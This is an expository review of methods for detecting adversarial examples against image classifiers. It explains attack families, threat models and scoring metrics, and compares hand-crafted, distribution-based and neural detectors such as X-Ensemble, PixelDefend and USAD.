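# Detecting adversarial examples: ensembles of neural sub-detectors compared with hand-crafted-feature and distribution-based detectors

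## Adversarial examples, attack families and how detectors are scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists well-known cases in which vision systems labelled stop signs as speed-limit signs and systems in high-security settings misidentified people wearing glasses. NIST classes the attack as evasion, which means that the attacker alters only the input and not the trained classifier. A detector is a separate program that inspects each input and flags the ones that look attacked, so that the system can reject them. The target classifier is the network that the attacker wants to fool and the detector protects.

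In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025), an adversarial image is altered slightly enough that a human annotator gives it the same label as the original, but the machine classifier's label changes. An attack algorithm can't consult a human at every step, so in practice a numerical limit on the size of the change replaces human judgment. *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) requires that the classifier label the original correctly and the altered version wrongly, and that the distance between the two images stay below a small threshold, ε. If the classifier still labels the altered image correctly, the attack has failed, and experimenters usually discard that image.

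The attacks exploit how a classifier computes its answer. An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, or three per pixel in colour. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives, and the outputs of the layers before the last are called hidden activations. The last layer produces one raw score per label, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, so logits of 2 and 1 become 0.73 and 0.27. The gradient of an output with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, how fast that output would rise or fall if the pixel became slightly brighter. Training a network also requires gradients, so an attacker who has a copy of the classifier can compute them easily.

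### Four ways to measure a small change

A four-pixel greyscale image can show how the measures differ. Suppose its brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.50, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.40, and an attacker changes them to 0.53, 0.16, 0.80 and 0.40. The changes are +0.03, −0.04, 0 and 0.

| Norm | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many pixels changed | 2 |
| L1 | the sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.07 |
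| L2 | the square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.05 |
| L∞ | the largest single change | 0.04 |

An attack family is a group of attacks that limit the same norm, and the choice of norm affects how the change to the image looks. Wang and colleagues set the L∞ limit for two of their attacks at 0.031, about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of tiny colour photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers per image. Shifting every number by 0.031 produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.7 and an L1 length of about 95, which looks like a faint film over the whole picture. An attacker who may change only three pixels can turn each of them from black to white. That change has an L0 size of 3 and an L∞ size of 1, and it looks like a few bright specks. A detector built to find the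 first kind of change might not detect the second.

### How the attacks choose their change

The simplest attack takes a single step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and then moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss:

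x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

FGSM belongs to the L∞ family because it changes no pixel by more than ε. The method is crude, but it caused one network in that paper to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM is designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest possible change.

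Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same idea in small steps. It starts from a random point within the permitted distance of the image, follows the gradient, and moves the result back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues ran it for up to 100 steps of 0.0078, with a limit of 0.031. Four steps in one direction would cover that distance, so most of the steps search within the limit. PGD began as an L∞ attack but also works under other norms.

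DeepFool, an L2 attack, searches for the smallest change that moves an image out of its correct class. If a classifier's boundary is straight, the shortest path across it is perpendicular to it. DeepFool treats the network's boundaries as straight near the current image, takes that perpendicular step, then recomputes the approximation and repeats until the label changes.

The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) minimises the sum of the size of the change and a penalty. The penalty shrinks as the score of the attacker's chosen label rises relative to the highest score among the other labels, until the chosen label leads by a margin k. A large k produces images that the classifier mislabels with high confidence, and *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) lists this version among the attacks used to fool detectors. CW has L0, L2 and L∞ variants. Wang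 and colleagues use the L2 variant and DDN ("decoupling direction and norm"), a gradient-based L2 attack that sets the direction and length of the change separately.

Two further attacks need no gradients. The one-pixel attack, from the L0 family, uses an evolutionary search. It proposes many candidate pixels and colours, keeps those that push the classifier furthest towards a wrong label, and varies them. Despite its name, it can alter more than one pixel, and Wang and colleagues allow three. The Square attack adds small coloured squares at random positions, again searching for the changes that mislead the classifier most, and has L2 and L∞ versions.

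An attack's name doesn't determine its family, because the same algorithm can run under different norms. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) uses PGD under L1, L2 and L∞, and CW under L2 and L∞. It also shows that the quantity the attacker maximises matters, even when the algorithm and norm stay fixed. In a toy problem with two classes, PGD with the usual loss moved points across the boundary into the other class's region. When PGD instead maximised Gini impurity, which rises as the classifier becomes less sure of its answer, the points tended to collect where the classifier was most uncertain. Some attacks have no norm constraint, such as one that slightly rotates and shifts the image.

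Attacks across these families can also be untargeted, where the attacker accepts any wrong label, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular one. Targeted attacks are harder and, according to Aldahdooh and colleagues, tend to need larger changes to the input, which could make them easier to detect.

### What the attacker knows

A grey-box attacker, as Wang and colleagues use the term, knows the classifier's structure and parameters but doesn't know that a detector is present. The resulting images are designed to fool the classifier, not to evade a detector. A black-box attacker doesn't know the classifier's structure or parameters, so they build a substitute classifier, attack that, and rely on transfer, the tendency of an image that fools one network to fool another. Transfer often fails, so Wang and colleagues score their detector in this setting only on the images that did fool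 the target classifier.

A detector-aware attacker knows both the classifier and the detector and looks for a single change to the input that fools the classifier and evades the detector. This is the hardest setting for the defender, and the most relevant one for anyone who expects attackers to study the defence. Aldahdooh and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows the type of detector but not its architecture or training data, and has to estimate them.

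Papers define terms for the attacker's knowledge differently, which makes results easy to misread. Aldahdooh and colleagues use "gray box" for an attacker who knows the classifier's training data but not its architecture. Granese and colleagues use "white-box" for full knowledge of the classifier, while Wang and colleagues reserve it for full knowledge of both the classifier and the defence. A detector that withstands "white-box" attacks in Granese and colleagues' sense may never have been tested against an attacker trying to evade detection. "Black-box" is also used loosely, often for an attacker who can send inputs to the classifier and read its outputs, as the one-pixel and Square attacks do.

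### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each input a suspicion score and flag everything above a threshold. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacked inputs that are flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

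AUROC scores a detector without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate across all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a random attacked input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For example, if three attacked images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the attacked image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.89.

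However, catching all three attacked images requires lowering the threshold to 0.4, which also flags one clean image in three. The false-positive rate at 95% detection measures these false alarms as the share of clean inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of attacks. Detectors with similar AUROC can differ widely on this measure. When Granese and colleagues tested detectors on rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images, two of them had almost the same AUROC, 0.885 and 0.880. At 95% detection, the first flagged 38.8% of clean images and the second 58.1%, too many for either to be much use as an automatic filter.

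Another way to score a detector is to fix its false alarm rate and report the share of attacks it detects. *Learning to Verify* (2026) sets its threshold so that the detector wrongly rejects 5% of clean inputs, and *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) targets 2%. When attacks are rare, even these rates can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

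If 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of clean inputs will raise mostly false alarms. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are clean. The detector catches 95 of the attacks and flags 4,995 clean inputs, so about 98% of its 5,090 alarms are false. Cutting the false-positive rate to 2% still leaves about 95% of alarms false. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about 1 clean input in 1,050.

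The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and a service under sustained attack would see a higher one. Test sets tend to have a far larger share of attacked inputs. *FeatureLens* (2025) uses 3,000 attacked and 3,000 clean images per attack, and the test set in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* is also half attacked. On such a set, only one in twenty alarms would be false for the detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is therefore a poor guide to deployment unless the test set has a realistic mix of attacked and clean inputs. AUROC doesn't depend on the mix, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but an AUROC of 0.98 doesn't show whether a detector would raise too many false alarms in deployment.

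### Which attacks the test contains

A detector trained on attacked images can score very differently depending on whether its training included the attack used in the test. In a known-attack test it did, and Wang and colleagues call such a detector "vaccinated". They train on eight attacks, targeted and untargeted versions of five algorithms, and test on each. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the defender a larger advantage by training a separate detector for each attack, which in effect assumes the defender knows which attack to expect.

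An unseen-attack test uses an attack that is absent from the training data. The same 2026 paper trains a detector on PGD and tests it on four other attacks without retraining. Such a test is more demanding when the new attack differs more from the training attacks. In the "unvaccinated" test of Wang and colleagues, the detector is trained on FGSM and DeepFool, then tested on PGD, CW, DDN and the one-pixel attack. PGD is close to a repeated FGSM, and CW and DDN use the same L2 norm as DeepFool. Only the one-pixel attack comes from a family absent from training, so good results on the other three are stronger evidence that the detector can handle new attacks from a familiar family than that it can handle new families.

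Both kinds of test present one attack at a time, but a real attacker could try several. Granese and colleagues proposed a simultaneous-attack test, which attacks a clean image in several ways under the same norm and the same ε, then discards the versions that fail to fool the classifier. The detector gets credit for an image only if it flags every remaining version. If a detector caught each of four versions 95% of the time, and its misses were independent, it would catch all four only 81% of the time. The rate would be higher if the misses tended to fall on the same images. The difficulty also depends on how many attacks are grouped together. At some values of ε, the L∞ group in *MEAD* combines FGSM, PGD, CW and others, while most other groups contain a single algorithm with several objectives. The attacks are still made without knowledge of the detector, so a good score doesn't show that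 the detector would withstand a detector-aware attacker.

In 2020, Wang and colleagues compared their ensemble, X-Ensemble, with rival detectors and concluded that neural networks extract the features of adversarial examples more effectively than traditional feature engineering. Their conclusion prompted two questions. Does an ensemble of neural networks trained on attacked images detect adversarial examples better than hand-crafted features or statistical models of clean data? And does any advantage hold against attacks that are new, simultaneous or aimed at the detector itself?

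## Detectors built on hand-crafted features or on the distribution of clean data

Wang and colleagues based their conclusion on a comparison with three published detectors. They chose TWS, a two-criteria test, to represent hand-crafted features, the Mahalanobis score to represent distribution-based methods, and PixelDefend to represent neural detectors other than their own. Each is closely related to other detectors that work on similar principles, and all these detectors differ considerably in what they measure and in whether they need attacked images for training.

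### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, start from the observation that images carry more detail than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker room to work in. Their detector simplifies ("squeezes") the image, runs the classifier on both versions and compares the predictions. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, describe the score as the largest change that any of the simplifications causes:

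score(x) = max over squeezers s of ‖h(x) − h(s(x))‖₁

Here h(x) is the classifier's list of probabilities and ‖·‖₁ is the L1 norm. If squeezing changes a two-class prediction from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.8), the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2.

One squeezer reduces the number of brightness levels. With 3 bits per colour value instead of 8, only eight levels remain, spaced 0.143 apart on the scale from 0 to 1. An attack that raises a value from 0.55 to 0.581 has no effect, because both round to 0.571. But a rise from 0.49 to 0.521 grows to 0.143, because the two values round to different levels. If pixel values are spread evenly, a shift of 0.031 moves about 22% of them to a different level, and the average shift over the image stays about the same. Rounding works much better on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which nearly every pixel is close to black or white.

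The other squeezer smooths the image. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes the isolated specks that an L0 attack leaves. A non-local version averages similar patches, even when they are far apart.

Feature squeezing needs only clean images to set a threshold with a chosen false-positive rate. It assumes that simplifying an image changes the classifier's prediction if the image was attacked, but not if it is clean. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) gives reason to doubt both parts of that assumption. It reports results for squeezing used to repair CIFAR-10 images instead of to detect attacks, and accuracy on clean images fell from 92% to 84%. When attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps, the classifier recovered the right label for 75% of DeepFool images and 78% of CW images, but for none of those from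 the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD. If squeezing doesn't correct the wrong label, the predictions before and after squeezing may well agree, which keeps the detection score low.

Xu and colleagues reported that feature squeezing detected 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false positives. They used eleven attacks made without knowledge of the detector. At the same false-positive rate on ImageNet, Yu and colleagues found that feature squeezing caught only 66.9% of PGD images and 30.4% of CW images with an L∞ limit of 0.03.

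### Natural scene statistics

The natural scene statistics (NSS) detector uses only the image's pixels, not the target classifier. Its technique comes from image-quality research, where engineers noticed that undistorted photographs share certain statistical regularities once local differences in brightness and contrast are removed.

The first step normalises each pixel:

Î(i,j) = (I(i,j) − μ(i,j)) / (σ(i,j) + C)

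I(i,j) is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of brightness in a small window around it, and C is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In an ordinary photograph, these normalised coefficients form a fairly smooth bell-shaped distribution around zero.

The second step fits a generalised Gaussian curve to the coefficients, with density proportional to exp(−(|x|/β)^α). β sets the width and α the shape. Setting α = 2 gives the normal distribution, and α = 1 gives a sharper peak and heavier tails. Multiplying each coefficient by its neighbour in four directions (horizontal, vertical and both diagonals) captures how adjacent pixels vary together. A four-parameter asymmetric curve describes each set of products, so the image reduces to 2 + 4 × 4 = 18 numbers. The last step trains a conventional classifier to separate clean images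 from attacked ones using these numbers. One such classifier is a support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between two groups of points.

This can work on a patch of clear sky, for example, because its brightness hardly varies. An FGSM attack that moves every pixel up or down by 0.031 therefore supplies most of the variation in the window, and after normalisation the coefficients cluster near +1 and −1 instead of forming a bell curve. On a patch of grass, the existing texture would hide the same attack.

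NSS assumes that attacks disturb these regularities in a recognisable way. Noise and heavy compression also disturb them, so the detector has to be trained on attacked images to tell the difference. Its final classifier therefore learns the statistical traces of the particular attacks in its training set. An attack that changes three pixels or rotates the picture leaves quite different traces, and a simultaneous-attack test can include several kinds of attack at once.

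### The two-criteria test

Yu and colleagues built TWS on two seemingly contradictory properties of clean images. Random noise should not change a clean image's label, yet an attack should be able to change it in very few steps.

A classifier can withstand large random noise but fail under a much smaller adversarial change because random noise moves an image very little in any one direction. An ImageNet photograph cropped to 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per number moves the image a distance of about 39, but typically only about 0.1 along any one chosen direction. If the nearest decision boundary is 0.5 away, an attacker can easily cross it by following the gradient, while the random noise almost never crosses it despite moving the image much farther.

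The first criterion adds Gaussian noise η with a chosen standard deviation and measures the change in the prediction:

Δ = ‖h(x) − h(x + η)‖₁

The second test runs PGD on the incoming image and counts the steps needed to change its label. Kₜ is the count when PGD targets a specific other label, and Kᵤ is the count when a change to any other label is enough. The detector rejects the image if Δ, Kₜ or Kᵤ exceeds its own threshold.

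An ordinary attack stops soon after it crosses a decision boundary, so the altered image sits in a thin region where noise easily changes the prediction again, and Δ is therefore large. An attacker could push the image deeper into the wrong class to make it stable, but then PGD needs more steps to get it out, so Kₜ rises. Yu and colleagues designed the test around this conflict because they expected attackers to know about the test. Against attackers who didn't know about it, the test caught 97.6% of PGD images and 98.1% of CW images on ImageNet at a 5% false-positive rate and an L∞ limit of 0.03. When they raised the limit to 0.1, which often leaves visible distortion, those rates fell to 89.6% and 57.0%.

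The second criterion is slow. Checking a clean image takes about five seconds on average, mostly because the untargeted attack has to run for many steps before the detector can rule out a high Kᵤ.

A more serious problem for the X-Ensemble comparison is that CIFAR-10 violates both assumptions, as Yu and colleagues found. Their CIFAR-10 classifier could withstand noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the ImageNet classifier. Images with fewer dimensions also tend to lie relatively further from a decision boundary, so clean CIFAR-10 images can fail the second criterion. Yu and colleagues recommended using the detector only where both assumptions hold. Wang and colleagues nevertheless tested it on CIFAR-10, where its AUROC against FGSM and PGD was near 0.5, and on Fashion-MNIST, whose greyscale images have only 784 dimensions. Those results are weak evidence about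 hand-crafted features in general.

Sources differ on whether TWS needs attacked images. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the methods that do. However, the test itself has no trained classifier, and clean images are enough to set its overall false-positive rate. Attacked images would help a designer choose the noise level or divide the permitted false positives among the three thresholds.

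### Kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality

Distribution-based detectors measure how closely a new image matches a collection of clean images. Most compare hidden activations instead of raw pixels, because a small change to the pixels can cause a large change in the later layers.

Kernel density estimation, which Feinman and colleagues applied to this problem in 2017, takes the activations z(x) of the last hidden layer and compares them with those of N clean training images from the predicted class:

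density(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ exp(−‖z(x) − z(xᵢ)‖² / b²)

Each training image contributes nearly 1 if its activations are very close to those of the new image and nearly 0 if they are far away. The bandwidth b determines what counts as close. The underlying assumption is that an attacked image can be labeled "cat" without its activations lying where those of real cats usually do. An attack that keeps changing the image after the label changes may break this assumption by moving the activations into the middle of the wrong class.

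As a second signal, Feinman and colleagues measured how much the classifier's outputs varied over several runs with different neurons switched off at random (dropout). They trained a separate classifier on both signals, which requires attacked examples, but each signal can instead have its own threshold. Using thresholds, Yu and colleagues caught 58.7% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 10% false-positive rate, compared with 89.2% for feature squeezing.

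Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma and colleagues introduced as a detector in 2018, looks at how quickly the distances to an image's neighbours grow. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of evenly scattered points inside it. In a solid volume, doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies the number by eight. The growth rate therefore gives an estimate of the dimension:

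LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

Here r₁ to rₖ are the distances from x to its k nearest clean neighbours, in increasing order. If a point lies on a line with neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, its LID is about 1.7. If the point moves 5 units off the line at right angles, the distances become 5.1, 5.4, 5.8 and 6.4. These are much more alike, so the LID rises to about 8.1.

Ma and colleagues assume that activations from clean images lie near a surface of fairly low dimension and that attacks push them off it. They computed the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at every layer and trained a logistic regression, a simple weighted classifier, to combine the values. Training this classifier requires attacked images. The method also has to search for neighbours whenever it checks an input, and Yun and colleagues count this extra computation as a drawback.

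### The Mahalanobis score

Lee and colleagues proposed a more compact description of clean activations in 2018. For each layer of the target classifier they compute the mean activation μ_c of every class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ that all the classes share. The matrix records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. A new image with activations f(x) receives the distance to its nearest class:

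D(x) = min over classes c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives a deviation more weight in directions where clean images vary little, whereas Euclidean distance weights all directions equally. For example, if two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to D for the first and 25 for the second.

The formula models each class as a Gaussian cloud, with the same shape and orientation for every class. Real activations may not fit this model, particularly in early layers, where images of one class can produce quite different activations. Lee and colleagues also shift the input slightly towards its nearest class before measuring the distance, which they found separates clean and abnormal inputs more clearly.

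At a single layer, the distance D requires only labelled clean images and a threshold. The full detector combines the distances from several layers using a logistic regression, which Lee and colleagues fit on clean and attacked examples. The weight given to each layer therefore depends on attacks, even though the distribution model is built only from clean data.

### Testing a batch instead of an image

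Two-sample tests give a verdict on a group of inputs. They compare a batch of recent queries with a reference set of clean images, under the null hypothesis that both come from the same distribution. The usual measure of difference is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[κ(x,x′)] + E[κ(y,y′)] − 2·E[κ(x,y)]

E denotes an average, x and x′ are clean images, y and y′ are queries, and the kernel κ measures how similar two inputs are. MMD² rises if the queries resemble each other more than they resemble the clean images.

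A permutation test converts this number into a decision. It pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times and computes the statistic for each split. If the batch is clean, the original split should look like any of the random ones. To keep false alarms at 5%, the test raises an alarm only when the statistic for the original split exceeds the 95th percentile of the values from the random splits.

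With a common kernel such as the Gaussian, MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical, so a large enough batch would reveal any difference. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *USAD* that an MMD test on the classifier's hidden activations detected 91% of fully attacked batches of 100 images, but 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. They attribute the lower rates on small batches to a mismatch between the statistic and the attacks, which often change the spread of the activations more than their average.

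USAD (Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection) replaces MMD with two statistics. The first, variance discrepancy, is the squared difference between the spread of the clean images and the spread of the queries. A set's spread is the average similarity of an image to itself minus the average similarity between different images. A Gaussian kernel gives every image a similarity of 1 to itself. If different clean images have an average similarity of 0.6 and different queries 0.8, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.2, and the statistic is (0.4 − 0.2)² = 0.04.

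The second statistic, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, measures local instability. For each image, USAD makes several copies with added Gaussian noise, passes them through the classifier and computes the covariance matrix of the resulting activations. It then applies the MMD formula to these matrices instead of to the images. The assumption is that attacked images lie close to decision boundaries, so their activations respond to noise differently from those of clean images.

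USAD combines the two statistics into a vector T and computes Tᵀ S⁻¹ T, where S is a covariance matrix estimated by repeatedly drawing pairs of subsets from the clean reference set. Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the weight of information that the two statistics share. A permutation test then sets the threshold, and no stage requires attacked images.

Zhou and colleagues prove that USAD's chance of a false alarm on a clean batch is at most the chosen level. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, it raised an alarm on 3.8% of clean batches at a 5% level. Against PGD images with an L∞ limit of 4 brightness steps, it detected every batch of ten in which all the images were attacked. The strongest competing test, which combines several kernels, detected 75% of these batches, and the older MMD test detected 29%.

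Clean queries in the batch make the task harder, as the results for batches of 50 show:

| Share of clean images in the batch | MMD on hidden activations | Variance discrepancy alone | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.828 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 60% | 0.196 | 0.998 | 0.900 |
| 80% | 0.052 | 0.778 | 0.350 |
| 100% (false alarms) | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.038 |

On batches that are 80% clean, the combined test does much worse than one of its components alone. The other component raised an alarm on only 6.6% of those batches, so it seems to have added more noise than information. Zhou and colleagues have a reason to keep both, because an attacker who knows the test can suppress the difference in spread more easily than the local instability.

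A batch of 50 images that is 80% clean still contains ten attacked ones. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and attacks arrive independently, about 95% of batches contain none and nearly all the rest contain one. USAD is therefore better suited to detecting a sustained campaign than an isolated attack, and after an alarm someone still has to find the attacked images. The false-alarm guarantee applies only while clean inputs match the reference set. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the test responds to differences in distribution whether or not an attacker caused them, so a harmless change in the mix of images can trigger it.

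### PixelDefend: a neural model of clean images

Song and colleagues wanted a statistical test that works on one image at a time. An earlier kernel test by Grosse and colleagues needed a large number of suspicious inputs. PixelDefend instead uses PixelCNN, a neural network that learns how probable an image is, and trains it on clean images alone. PixelCNN reads the image row by row and predicts each value from those before it:

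p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

For a CIFAR-10 image, the product has 3,072 factors, so it is very sensitive to small changes that cover the whole picture. If an attack lowers each factor by 1%, the likelihood of the image is divided by more than 10 trillion.

The likelihood of an image means little in isolation, so PixelDefend ranks it against the likelihoods of the N training images:

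p-value = (1 + number of training images with likelihood ≤ p(x)) / (N + 1)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If 499 of them are no more likely under PixelCNN than the new image, the p-value is 500/50,001, or about 0.01. A detector that flags everything below 0.05 should flag about 5% of clean images. This estimate could be wrong if PixelCNN assigned higher likelihoods to its training images than to other clean images, but Song and colleagues found that the p-values of unseen clean images were almost uniform, as the estimate requires.

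PixelDefend relies on attacks making images less probable. Song and colleagues found that all the attacks they tried did this, although DeepFool and CW, which make smaller changes, were harder to detect. They also noted that the test is one-sided, so it can easily miss a change that makes an image more probable. Random noise of 8 brightness steps lowered the p-values considerably, even though it reduced one classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 92% to 87%. An image with a low p-value is therefore unusual, but the classifier may still label it correctly.

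PixelDefend also has a repair stage, which searches for a more probable image close to the input and passes that image to the classifier. Detection doesn't depend on this stage. Neither stage uses the target classifier's parameters, so the same PixelCNN can protect different classifiers trained on the same kind of images.

### Why the three labels overlap

Wang and colleagues classify PixelDefend as neural because a network extracts its features. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, describes the same network as an approximation of the distribution of clean data, which makes PixelDefend a distribution-based detector. Both descriptions are accurate, because PixelDefend uses a neural network to approximate that distribution.

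The other labels have similar problems. The Mahalanobis score is distribution-based, but it measures activations that a neural network learned. TWS is hand-crafted in that its designers chose what to measure, but every measurement requires running the target network. A newer detector by Yun and colleagues fits all three labels. They train small networks on clean images to reconstruct a classifier's intermediate activations from its final hidden layer, then use a formula they designed to compute a score that rises when the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. They combine this score with a measure of how unstable the output is, and set the threshold on clean images.

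Surveys have tried other divisions. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe one that separates supervised detectors, which train on attacked images, from unsupervised ones, which train only on clean images. Another distinguishes auxiliary models, statistical models and tests of whether predictions stay consistent when the input or the classifier changes. Feature squeezing and TWS would both belong with the consistency tests. The supervised division cuts across the labels that Wang and colleagues use:

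| Detector | What it measures | Attacked images in training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | change in prediction after simplification | no |
| NSS | statistics of normalised pixels | yes |
| TWS | stability under noise and steps to a boundary | not for the test itself; possibly for its settings |
| Kernel density | closeness to clean activations | only if a classifier combines the signals |
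| LID | growth in distance to clean neighbours | yes |
| Mahalanobis | distance to the nearest class mean | yes, to weight the layers |
| USAD | difference between a batch and clean images | no |
| PixelDefend | rank of the image's likelihood | no |

These differences in training data matter for the claim that neural networks beat traditional feature engineering. X-Ensemble and PixelDefend both use neural networks, but only X-Ensemble trains on attacked images. An advantage over PixelDefend could therefore come from the attacked training data, and an advantage over TWS could come from either the data or the network. NSS, which Wang and colleagues didn't include, would make a cleaner comparison because it also trains on attacked images but uses hand-crafted features.

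## Neural sub-detectors and the ways of combining them

A learned detector is a neural network trained on labelled examples of clean and attacked images. Training adjusts the network's weights until it can tell the two apart, so its designers don't have to specify which properties separate them. They still choose the network's input, the attacks in its training set and, if there are several networks, how to combine their outputs.

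### A small network attached to the classifier

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) proposed an early design in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained a 32-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, made an attacked copy of every training image, and froze the classifier's weights. They then attached a small convolutional network to one of the classifier's layers and trained it to estimate, from that layer's activations, the probability that the image was attacked. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so it can recognise a local pattern wherever it occurs.

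Against FGSM and its iterative version, the detector worked best on a layer in the middle of the classifier, where the activations represent fairly abstract features but keep their full spatial resolution. A later layer worked best against DeepFool. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector's accuracy exceeded 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and 90% for attacks that cut it below 10%. These results were surprising in 2017 because people could see no difference between the clean and attacked images. However, they don't determine the false-positive rate, because a detector with 90% accuracy on such a test set could flag anywhere from 0% to 20% of the clean images.

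A detector's accuracy on a new attack depended on which attack it was trained on. In a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a detector trained on FGSM had an accuracy of 84% against the iterative L∞ attack but only 61% against the L2 version of DeepFool, where guessing gives 50%. A detector trained on the L∞ version of DeepFool scored between 81% and 91% on all five attacks. On CIFAR-10, though, detectors trained on DeepFool transferred poorly. Detectors trained on small changes to images generally worked on larger changes, but those trained on large changes worked less well on smaller ones.

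Metzen and colleagues suggested that the classifier's decision boundaries run close to the surface on which real images lie and almost parallel to it. An attack moves an image off that surface towards a nearby boundary, and the detector can learn the directions of such moves from its training data. This works for a new attack only if that attack chooses its changes to the image in a similar way to the training attacks. One goal they set for future work was a detector that reliably catches many kinds of attack, and X-Ensemble is one attempt to build it.

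### Why gradients might reveal an attack

X-Ensemble gives most of its networks an interpretation map instead of the image or its activations. An interpretation map is an image-sized array showing how strongly each pixel influences the classifier's output. The simplest one contains the gradient of a label's logit with respect to each pixel, and an attacker uses the same quantity. To push an image towards label t, an attack repeatedly changes pixel (i,j) as follows:

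x(i,j) ← x(i,j) − α · (∂L/∂F_t) · g_t(i,j)

L is the attacker's loss, F_t is the logit of label t, g_t(i,j) is the gradient of that logit with respect to the pixel, and α is the step size. Wang and colleagues infer that pixels with large gradients change most, and that the attack continues until those gradients have shrunk. The attacker limits the distance between the original and altered images, but not the distance between their gradient maps.

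They also give a more intuitive argument. When a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a dog, the influential pixels should lie mostly on the dog. If an attack makes it label the same photograph "frog", the map shows which pixels support "frog", and there is little reason for those pixels to form a sensible shape.

The argument about large gradients fits L2 attacks better than L∞ attacks, because FGSM and the L∞ version of PGD use only the gradient's sign. The formula also simplifies the usual loss, which depends on the logits of all the labels and not only on F_t. The argument about misplaced influence doesn't depend on either point, but it could also apply to clean images that the classifier mislabels, because they too get a map for the wrong label.

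Wang and colleagues support the link with a small experiment on three L2 attacks. They zeroed the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients in each attacked image, and the attacks' success rate fell from 100% to 64–67%. They didn't compare this with zeroing a random 5%. Since DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, almost any disturbance might undo some of its attacks, so the experiment doesn't establish that the pixels with large gradients are the altered ones.

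### Four interpretation maps

X-Ensemble uses four kinds of map, which Wang and colleagues chose to be as different from one another as possible. Each map is for label l, the one that the classifier predicts. The vanilla gradient is the plain derivative of that label's logit:

g(i,j) = ∂F_l(x) / ∂x(i,j)

This can be misleading where the output has levelled off. Suppose a score rises with a pixel's brightness up to 0.5 and then stays flat. At a brightness of 0.8 the gradient is zero, although the pixel is responsible for the whole score. The integrated gradient avoids the problem by averaging gradients along a straight path from a blank image x′ to the real one:

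g(i,j) = (x(i,j) − x′(i,j)) · ∫₀¹ [∂F_l(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂x(i,j)] dt

In practice Wang and colleagues approximate the integral with 50 steps, which makes this map far more expensive than a single gradient.

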